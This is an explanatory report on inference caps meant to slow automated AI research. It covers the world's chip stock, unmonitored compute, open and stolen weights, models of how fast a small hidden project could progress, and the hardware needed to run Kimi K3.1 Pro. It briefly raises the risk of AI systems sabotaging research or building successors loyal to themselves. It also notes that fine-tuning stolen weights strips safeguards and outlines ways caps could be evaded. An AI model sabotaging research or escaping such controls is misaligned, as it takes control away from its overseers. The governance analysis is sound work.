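# How far limits on running AI models reach: open weights, stolen weights and hardware no regulator can see

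## What an inference cap is and which computing power it can bind

An inference cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computing power that companies or governments may use to run artificial intelligence (AI) models, as distinct from training them. Proposals for these caps come from a wider debate about whether to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, and they mainly address the use of AI models to do AI research. How well a cap would work depends on its reach, meaning the share of the relevant computing power and models that its enforcers can find and control.

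### Training, inference and automated researchers

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, usually a long job on many thousands of chips. Inference is running the trained model, which means using chips to compute an output from an input.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, divides inference into two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel and store intermediate results in fast memory. During decoding, they produce the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, reading the model's weights and the stored results from memory for each one. Operators therefore process many requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves hundreds of users. Past a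 certain number of simultaneous requests, the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, and each further request only slows the others down.

An automated researcher is a running copy of a model that does AI research tasks, such as writing code or interpreting an experiment, with little or no human help. It works only while chips compute its output, which takes up part of their arithmetic capacity and memory, so the chips available for inference limit how many automated researchers can work at once.

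Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The result was 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests (8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out) and 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which represent the long tasks of AI agents. If each user needs at least 35 tokens per second, as Epoch AI assumed, the chips could serve at most about 570 million of the short requests at once, or about 14 million of the long ones. Research probably resembles the long requests more than the short ones. The estimate is specific to one model, and outsiders know little about how the leading companies build theirs.

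The number of copies also depends on how much computation each one uses for its task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could then run "millions" of copies of it. Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers use a hundred times more inference per task to get better answers, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

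### Why some people want a limit

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays fixed. The supposed mechanism is a loop in which automated researchers find a more efficient algorithm, the same chips can then run more or better researchers, and these find the next improvement sooner. The loop needs no new chip factories, so the years it takes to build them would not slow it. It may still peter out if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research needs many more experiments than the chips allow.

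People who want to slow such a process mostly want more time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, starts from the risk that AI permanently disempowers or kills humanity. The group, which forecasts AI development, argues that extra time is worth most late in an explosion, because going too quickly is most dangerous then and the AI systems of that stage could help with safety research. It also wants to delay the point at which AI systems can sabotage the research they do or build successors loyal to themselves. Shortly before the paper came out, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

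Limiting inference is an obvious way to slow automated researchers, since they do their work through inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three regimes that set thresholds for computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). An American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and the emerging British code has no statutory force. None of the three imposes any duty based on inference, even though a developer can make up for less training with more inference. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer.

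### Forms a limit can take

A ceiling on total inference, for a company or a whole country, applies equally to every use. Enforcers have to know how many chips are running models, but not what the models are doing. Much of the burden falls on ordinary users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figures rest on weak proxies, but if they are even roughly right, a ceiling set near today's use would soon leave customers as well as researchers with less inference than they want.

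A cap on a developer's internal research use would not restrict its customers, but someone would have to separate research from everything else the company runs, and the usual accounts do not draw that line in the right place. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development and inference for customers. An automated researcher is technically inference but would presumably be counted under research and development. Such use is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, coding-agent usage by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

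Regulators could instead require companies to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for outside customers, which would limit what is left for research. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish. Such a minimum limits training runs and experiments as well as the company's own inference, since all of these must fit into the remainder. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, because the company would have no computing power left for training.

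The remaining form is a ban on using the newest models for research. In the same group's example, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a rule lowers the quality of the automated researchers, but a developer could still run as many of the older models as its chips allow.

Research ceilings, customer shares and bans on new models all work through a developer that answers to the regulator, so they don't restrict someone who runs a copy of a model without that developer. A ceiling on total inference could in principle cover everyone, provided that its enforcers can find the chips.

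### The world's stock of AI chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so counting them requires a common unit. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

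The unit measures a chip's rated speed, but memory often limits the speed of inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI released an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, the running of AI agents on long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An average H100e could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start. A cap fixed in H100e would loosen each year as newer chips replaced older ones, unless regulators kept revising the number.

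Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all were running, since chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation, and if it takes two, about 12 million. The 20 million H100e should not be confused with the number of physical chips, which was also roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Most estimates in Epoch AI's database have 90% confidence intervals that span a factor of about two. The database covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which leaves out the gaming cards in home computers, and it still counts chips that have gone out of service.

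The stock tripled during 2025. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs, a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

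Because the stock of chips is growing, a hidden pool of fixed size becomes a smaller share of it each year, but enforcers who miss a constant percentage of chips miss more of them each year. One percent of the stock sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100e, about a third of what Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the time.

Customs records and production data suggest that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator with access to those five companies' records could account for most of the world's AI computing power.

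A cap on only the five leading developers would leave about half of the world's running AI chips, or more, untouched. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together the five had about 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the chips then running, depending on the installation delay. The rest went to recommender systems, image and video generators, smaller AI companies, cloud customers of all kinds and people running open models.

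### The conditions for a cap to bind

A cap can bind a particular chip only if four conditions hold. Enforcers must know that the chip exists and where it is. The law or agreement must apply to the chip's owner. Somebody must be able to identify the user, who is often not the owner. The cap must regulate the person or company that holds the model.

Governments can most easily learn about chips that sit together in large numbers. Training a frontier model favours a single huge data centre with an enormous electricity supply, which is hard to hide. Operators can spread inference over many smaller sites much more easily, as Ord notes, so a government that watches only the largest data centres may see most of the training but miss much of the inference.

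Even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI companies, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Several researchers have therefore proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities, much as banks do. Ansari observes that these checks suit training, where a few large customers book long jobs, better than inference, which consists of many small requests, often generated by software.

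Whoever holds the weights decides how a model runs. As long as only the developer has them, every user has to go through the developer's servers, where it can record, slow or refuse requests. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer loses that control. A new holder can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), and Ansari finds that this removes the safeguards built into the model.

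A cap may still work when one condition fails, if the others hold. Ord argued that a thief who steals a model's weights still has to pay for inference, and that at the scale at which companies run leading models this would cost much more than the training that the theft saved. The same reasoning makes public weights less useful to anyone with few chips. He was describing a scenario in which training levels off while the inference spent on each task keeps growing. But Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly, and the thief or the downloader would then need fewer chips for the same work.

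The available tools look weak against a determined government. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on inference and found that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. These are one author's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The ratings also draw on evidence from large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models that people run on their own machines as a gap in coverage.

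Chips outside a cap's registration or inspection are unmonitored compute, sometimes called "dark compute". Five pools of computing power, some of them unmonitored, each fail at least one condition. Anyone may download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model, so the owner of a single server can use one without going through a regulated developer. People with home computers and gaming cards can pool them over the internet, and no register lists those chips. Smuggled AI chips in China are outside the records of the companies that sold them and the jurisdiction that banned their export. Countries outside the coalition that adopts a cap own chips to which the coalition's law does not apply, and their companies can rent more abroad from providers who may not know who the real user is. A government that steals a frontier model can run it in its own data centres, where the company that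 trained it has no control over its use.

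## How much research a small pool of chips can do

Anyone who runs automated researchers on chips that a cap misses will probably have far fewer chips than a leading AI company. How much the shortage slows them depends on how computing power turns into better software. Economists and forecasters have built simple models of that process, which rest on thin data but can be used to compare a project of OpenAI's size with one that has a few thousand chips.

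### The research production model

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation that economists know from Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation. Let A stand for the level of AI software, measured so that a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, or brings some other gain worth as much. Software then improves at the rate

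dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

where R is research input and θ is a constant. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and research input stays the same, software grows by a smaller percentage each year. The parallelisation exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many researchers work at once. With λ = 1, twice the research input gives twice the pace. With λ = 0.5 it gives only 1.4 times the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work.

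Research input has two ingredients, AI labour (L) and computing power for experiments (E). Whitfill and Wu combine them with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, a standard formula in economics:

R = [w · E^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on experiments, and ρ measures how easily one ingredient can replace the other. If ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes E^w · L^(1−w), and more labour always helps, but less and less. If ρ is negative, the scarcer ingredient limits output, however much of the other is added. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is above 1 in the first case, exactly 1 in the second and below 1 in the third.

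The feedback loop works through labour. If K is the computing power that runs automated researchers and one researcher needs c of it at the start, then L = A · K/c. Labour therefore grows as the software improves, while E and K stay constant. Whitfill and Wu also include human researchers in L, but these matter little once AI does nearly all the work.

### The same path, stretched in time

Suppose that a small pool has the same software as some larger reference project but only a fraction s of its computing power, split between experiments and inference in the same proportions. The pool's experiment compute is sE, and its AI labour is A · sK/c, which is sL. Its research input is therefore

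[w · (sE)^ρ + (1 − w) · (sL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = s · R

because s^ρ comes out of the bracket as a common factor and the outer exponent turns it back into s. Whenever the two projects are at the same level of software, the pool improves at s^λ times the speed of the reference project. This is true at every level of A. So the pool passes through the same levels in the same order, and every step takes s^(−λ) times as long.

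| Pool's share of the reference project's compute | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9 times as long | 14 times | 200 times |
| 3% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 33 times |
| 15% | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |

If an explosion takes the reference project one year, a pool with 0.5% of the chips needs about five, 14 or 200 years, depending on λ. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 0.5% share would be about 8,500 H100e, a 3% share 51,000 and a 15% share 255,000. Pool size matters less when λ is low. At λ = 0.3, a pool with thirty times as many chips is less than three times as fast.

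In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives numbers for converting these ratios into calendar time. The paper starts with a company that has replaced every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes that software doubled about every three months in the early 2020s and that progress becomes eight times faster when full automation begins, with a range from 2 to 32. It sets ρ at zero, weights labour and experiments equally, and uses λ = 0.6.

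With these values, the reference project takes about 11 days to double its software for the first time. A pool with 15% of its compute takes about five weeks, one with 3% takes three months, and one with 0.5% takes nine months. So a pool with about 3% of the company's chips would improve its software roughly as fast as the whole frontier did with human researchers, and a smaller pool would be slower. This break-even share depends heavily on how much full automation is assumed to speed up progress. It is about 0.3% for a 32-fold speed-up and about 31% for a twofold one.

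The exponent is mostly a matter of judgement. Forethought's 0.6 applies to a small pool because the pool is short of both labour and experiment compute. Its other figure, 0.3, applies when labour alone grows and experiment compute stays the same. A variant in the same paper assumes that duplication wastes only labour, never experiments. This raises the exponent for a whole pool to 0.8, so a pool with 0.5% of the compute takes 69 times as long instead of 24. Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of about 0.22 for experiment compute alone. Adding Forethought's 0.3 for labour gives a lower total of about 0.5.

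The share s is the compute of a single project relative to the reference project. If 30 groups that do not cooperate each hold 0.5% of the reference compute, they hold 15% in total, but each progresses only as fast as a project with 0.5%, and they mostly repeat one another's work. The share rises if the reference project is itself capped. If a cap cuts a company to a tenth of its former research compute, a hidden project with 0.5% of the original amount has 5% of what the company still uses. At λ = 0.5, the hidden project is then about 4.5 times slower than the company, compared with 14 times slower before the cap.

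### Whether an explosion happens at all

In this model, the size of a pool of chips sets the speed of an explosion but doesn't affect whether one occurs, because neither the share s nor the number of chips appears in the condition for one. Whitfill and Wu derive that condition for three cases. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's part of research feeds back, so λ(1−w) must exceed β. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute for experiments limits research input, so an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible.

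A low λ therefore narrows the gap between small and large projects, but for a given β it also makes an explosion less likely for any of them.

Researchers often express this condition as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared growth in software efficiency, which doubled about every six months, with growth in the number of researchers. Software had probably grown faster, which implies an r above 1. Forethought's later paper started with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It raised this to about 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because developers improve models after the main training run. It then lowered the figure to 3 because experiments would get no new chips, to 1.7 because researchers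 would have no new scale of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because they would have found many of the easy gains before full automation. Each adjustment is a guess, and several are far larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

Forethought then drew the main parameters at random many times, with r between 0.4 and 3.6, and simulated progress with compute held fixed. In about 60% of the runs, software improvements alone produced more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. In about 20%, they produced more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with chips and software both improving. The simulations include a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting software, and r declines as software approaches it. With the median values, acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the reference project gets ten years of progress in one year,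 a pool with 3% of the compute takes just under six years at λ = 0.5, which is still faster than the recent pace.

All of this assumes that AI can do all of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the period when it cannot. He divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a chip can do on those tasks. He holds human researchers and inference compute fixed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers is spread over more tasks. In this model, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

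Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing two growth rates. The inference compute needed for a given result has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at frontier laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, he uses the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and gets 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his 200,000 random draws. He warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the input data are noisy and come from different periods. His model leaves out compute for experiments.

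Under his result, a small pool still follows the stretched path, but how small it is depends on human researchers as well as chips. Research output in his model shrinks in proportion only when both shrink together. A government that hides a few chips but can assign plenty of scientists to them therefore loses less output than it would if output fell in proportion to chips, at least until AI can do almost everything.

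Whether the loop already sustains itself is a separate matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published a rough calculation in September 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

- The return to research, which they put at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year.
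- The gain in capability from better software, about 6.5 in the units of their index.
- The increase in research productivity from one more index point, which nobody has measured well.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so one more point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if the newer model had made the company's research 15% more productive.

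Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each index point gained since early 2025 raised productivity by about 9%. Studies found no clear benefit from AI at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The index had since risen 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' figure too high, and the index score they use is for a different model. But an average over the whole period probably understates the most recent gains, which they believe are rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests AI labour has become much more valuable. It also means that research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, so the return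 to research may be lower than they assumed.

In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. Contributors to that project estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. These results come from a single run on a single task. If they are typical, a modest pool of chips is already enough to get most of the improvements today's agents can find, and a company with a hundred times the chips gets little more out of them until it has better models.

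### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

The sharpest disagreement is over σ (or ρ). Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that, because machine learning relies on experiments, automated researchers would soon spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Epoch AI supported this argument with an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates from this estimate that, with equal weights on labour and experiments, an unlimited number of perfect automated researchers could make progress at most about six times as fast as today. Economists' estimates for other industries run from ρ = −1.2 to ρ = −0.15, which would limit progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace.

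Forethought thinks these estimates apply poorly to an intelligence explosion. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands. They also cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. AIs doing research might reorganise in days.

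Forethought's most important reply is that the scarce input is the number of experiments, and more efficient software lets each experiment use less compute. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that software progress doesn't make more of those possible. But over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer such experiments were possible each year, and algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly depend on experiments of that size, but weaker evidence about the future, since developers were adding researchers and chips throughout.

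Forethought estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0 and concludes that bottlenecks would probably bind only in the late stages of an explosion. It gives a 10 to 40% chance of a very large one, in which effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. But the formula implies that bottlenecks could matter more in the early stages than Forethought's conclusion suggests. If AI labour grows 1,000-fold, close to Forethought's starting point for full automation, research input rises 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only about tenfold at ρ = −0.2.

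Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 (27 observations, each covering one company in one year). If companies use much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two must be good substitutes. A regression of compute per researcher on the ratio of wages to compute prices gave σ = 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible. Then they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the size of its training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

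The two estimates disagree about as much as they could, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which badly weakens the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that nearly reverses the assumed proportion, with only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year going into final training runs and the rest into experiments. The first estimate is also weak, because it dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way.

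Much of this dispute doesn't affect the comparison between a small project and a large one. A pool with the same software and the same split between labour and experiments as the largest company reaches the bottleneck at the same level of software, but later. If σ is below 1, progress fizzles out in both. The exception is the version with near-frontier experiments, where the size of the model each project is trying to build matters.

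### Is there a minimum scale?

The derivation assumes that computing power is perfectly divisible, so that 1% of the chips can do 1% of the experiments. But real experiments can't be divided indefinitely, and a pool below some size may be unable to run any useful ones.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power past innovations took, to learn whether caps on it would slow algorithmic progress. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports strict limits on AI development. He listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate how many operations each took to develop and how fast the hardware was. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations equal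 to the number used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used a single machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they rearranged the same mathematics to run faster, though testing some of them took many chips at once.

These requirements are growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to perform that many operations, and eight would take four years. A pool with 0.5% of OpenAI's 2025 compute, about 8,500 H100e, has well over the 1,000 H100s needed. A single server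 has far fewer, although Barnett's count suggests that one could have been enough to develop many of the older ideas.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, and many of the papers he used did not test whether the innovation still worked at full scale. Both omissions make the research appear to have needed less compute than it did. But he notes that researchers with few chips would design smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. He counts each innovation equally, so half of the list may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. He also covers only pretraining, while a growing part of AI development happens afterwards.

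Having fewer chips slows training more than it slows research, because the parallelisation exponent does not apply to a training run of fixed size. On a fraction s of the chips, the run takes 1/s times as long. A run that takes the reference project three months would take a pool with 15% of its compute 20 months, one with 3% more than eight years, and one with 0.5% fifty years. To train the same model in three months, the smallest pool would first have to make training 200 times more efficient, which takes between seven and eight doublings. Forethought's results hardly changed when it added retraining time to its simulations by assuming that developers spend some of their software gains on shorter training runs. But it simulated a full-sized developer, which does not first have to make up for a shortage of chips.

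Researchers with a small pool of chips can put off retraining for a while by improving a model they already have. They can fine-tune the weights, build better tools around the model or reduce the compute needed for inference. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind, made after the main training run, often helped more on particular tasks than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Nobody knows how far such work can go without a new base model, and Forethought suspects that returns diminish steeply.

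There is also evidence that new algorithms help large projects more. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the usual model, capability depends on algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, A · T, so better algorithms can always make up for fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) · T, in which algorithms help only until A matches T and capability cannot exceed T². In that case, the size of the pool limits how far an explosion can go. A pool with 3% of the reference project's training compute would have a capability ceiling about 0.1% as high, in whatever units measure capability.

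Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading for small projects. Researchers may have found mainly algorithms that suit large training runs because their employers kept buying more chips and had little use for anything else. A project that knew it would never have more chips would look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories do today. If it found them, the gap between the two growth rates would be a poor guide to what a hidden project could achieve.

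Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier experiments have the same ambiguity. A pool with 3% of the reference project's compute can run only 3% as many experiments on models as large as that project's, possibly less than one. If it settles for models 3% as large, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as the reference project, measured against its own smaller frontier, but the models are worse.

### Unequal software and leaks

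The pool may also start with worse software. In the production model, this delays the pool, which must first reach the reference project's starting level at its own slow pace. With Forethought's median values, software ten times less efficient reduces the percentage growth rate by only about 11%, so almost all of the disadvantage comes from having to close the tenfold gap, which takes a little over three doublings. At about nine months per doubling, a pool with 0.5% of the compute would need more than two years to reach that level.

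Worse software can also make the AI researchers less capable. Cunningham and colleagues use older work by Epoch AI on trading training compute for inference to estimate how many extra copies make up for a weaker model. Closing a gap of 16 points on the capabilities index, the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, would take 11 to 120 times as much inference compute. The range is wide because the estimate combines two studies of different tasks and model generations. Using a model that far behind would cut the effective workforce of a pool already short of chips by a further factor of ten or a hundred.

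Tadepalli doubts that running more copies of a model can always make up for the model being less capable. He finds it absurd that, under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If the pool's model cannot do certain research tasks at all, more copies will not help, and the pool must use human experts for those tasks or wait for a better model. On this view, a small pool with a very good model is more dangerous than a large one with a mediocre model, and the people enforcing a cap should worry at least as much about where the best weights are as about where the chips are.

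The derivation assumes that each project relies only on its own discoveries, but research ideas also spread through publications, departing employees and released models, which helps the pool. Suppose that every improvement by the leader reaches the pool after a fixed delay of, say, a year. The pool's software is then never more than a year behind, however few chips it has, and the pool needs its own research only to narrow that gap. Much of this spread happens in the open. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and he thinks that even this overstates the company's share, since developers tend to cite their own work.

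A pool that learns of a better training method through a leak still has to do the long training run, whereas leaked weights save it that run. Both kinds of leak depend on the leader's progress, so a cap that slows the leader also slows the leaks. At λ = 0.5, a company cut to a tenth of its research compute makes discoveries about a third as fast, and the pool receives them at that slower rate. If the cap stops the leader's research completely, the pool keeps what has already leaked but has to do any further research with its own chips.

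## Open-weight models on a single server

A project that obtains a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, and some developers publish their weights so that anyone can avoid that cost. In early November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Anyone can now run the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that it came first among open-weight models, and thirteenth among all models, on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for long tasks.

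### The hardware one model needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 104 billion of them. The rest must still be in the chips' fast memory, because the next token may need different ones. IT之家 reports that the weights take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, more than a consumer graphics card can hold.

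Most published speed tests cover K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The two models have the same number of parameters. On the Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training (training done after the main run). Moonshot also replaced some layers with ones that need less computation on long inputs, so K3.1 Pro may run a little faster. K3's files take up 1.56 TB.

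The easiest way to run K3 is on a single server with eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of a free program for running language models. The model only just fits. It takes 16 of Nvidia's slightly older B200 chips, since eight of those have about 1.5 TB of memory in total. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, according to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. A larger installation is more efficient because it has more memory left over for users' requests. Splitting the model across a few chips gives each user a fast response, but few users fit at once.

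On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM produced 118 tokens per second for a single user, and 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. Neither figure measures how many users the chips could serve together. A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3, running on 16 older H200 chips in two linked machines, produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and a total of 147 for 54 simultaneous requests. The total was still rising at that point, and the H200 loses speed because it has to convert the model's 4-bit numbers into another format. But the prompts were short, which makes the work easier than an agent's.

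Memory limited the H200 machines more than these speeds suggest. With the weights loaded and a safety margin set aside, they had room for about 309,000 tokens of stored input and output. An agent partway through a long task may need more than 100,000 tokens, so two or three such agents would have filled the space. Operators can move waiting agents' stored data to ordinary memory or disks and fetch it back later, which makes room for more agents but slows the work somewhat.

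### From H100e to running agents

The number of agents that a pool of chips can run at once is approximately

N = f · H · q / (v · u)

where H is the size of the pool in H100e and f is the fraction of it that runs agents rather than experiments. The output of one H100e, in tokens per second, is q. An agent writes v tokens per second while it is working, and u is the fraction of its time that it spends writing, as opposed to waiting for a program or an experiment to finish. The formula applies only to pools big enough to hold the model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro that means about 20 H100e, since a B300 counts as roughly 2.4.

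As a starting assumption, all the chips run agents and the agents never wait, so f and u are both 1. For v, we can use the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI assumed for each user, which comes to about 3 million tokens a day per agent. q is harder to estimate because it depends on the model, the length of the inputs and the skill of the operator.

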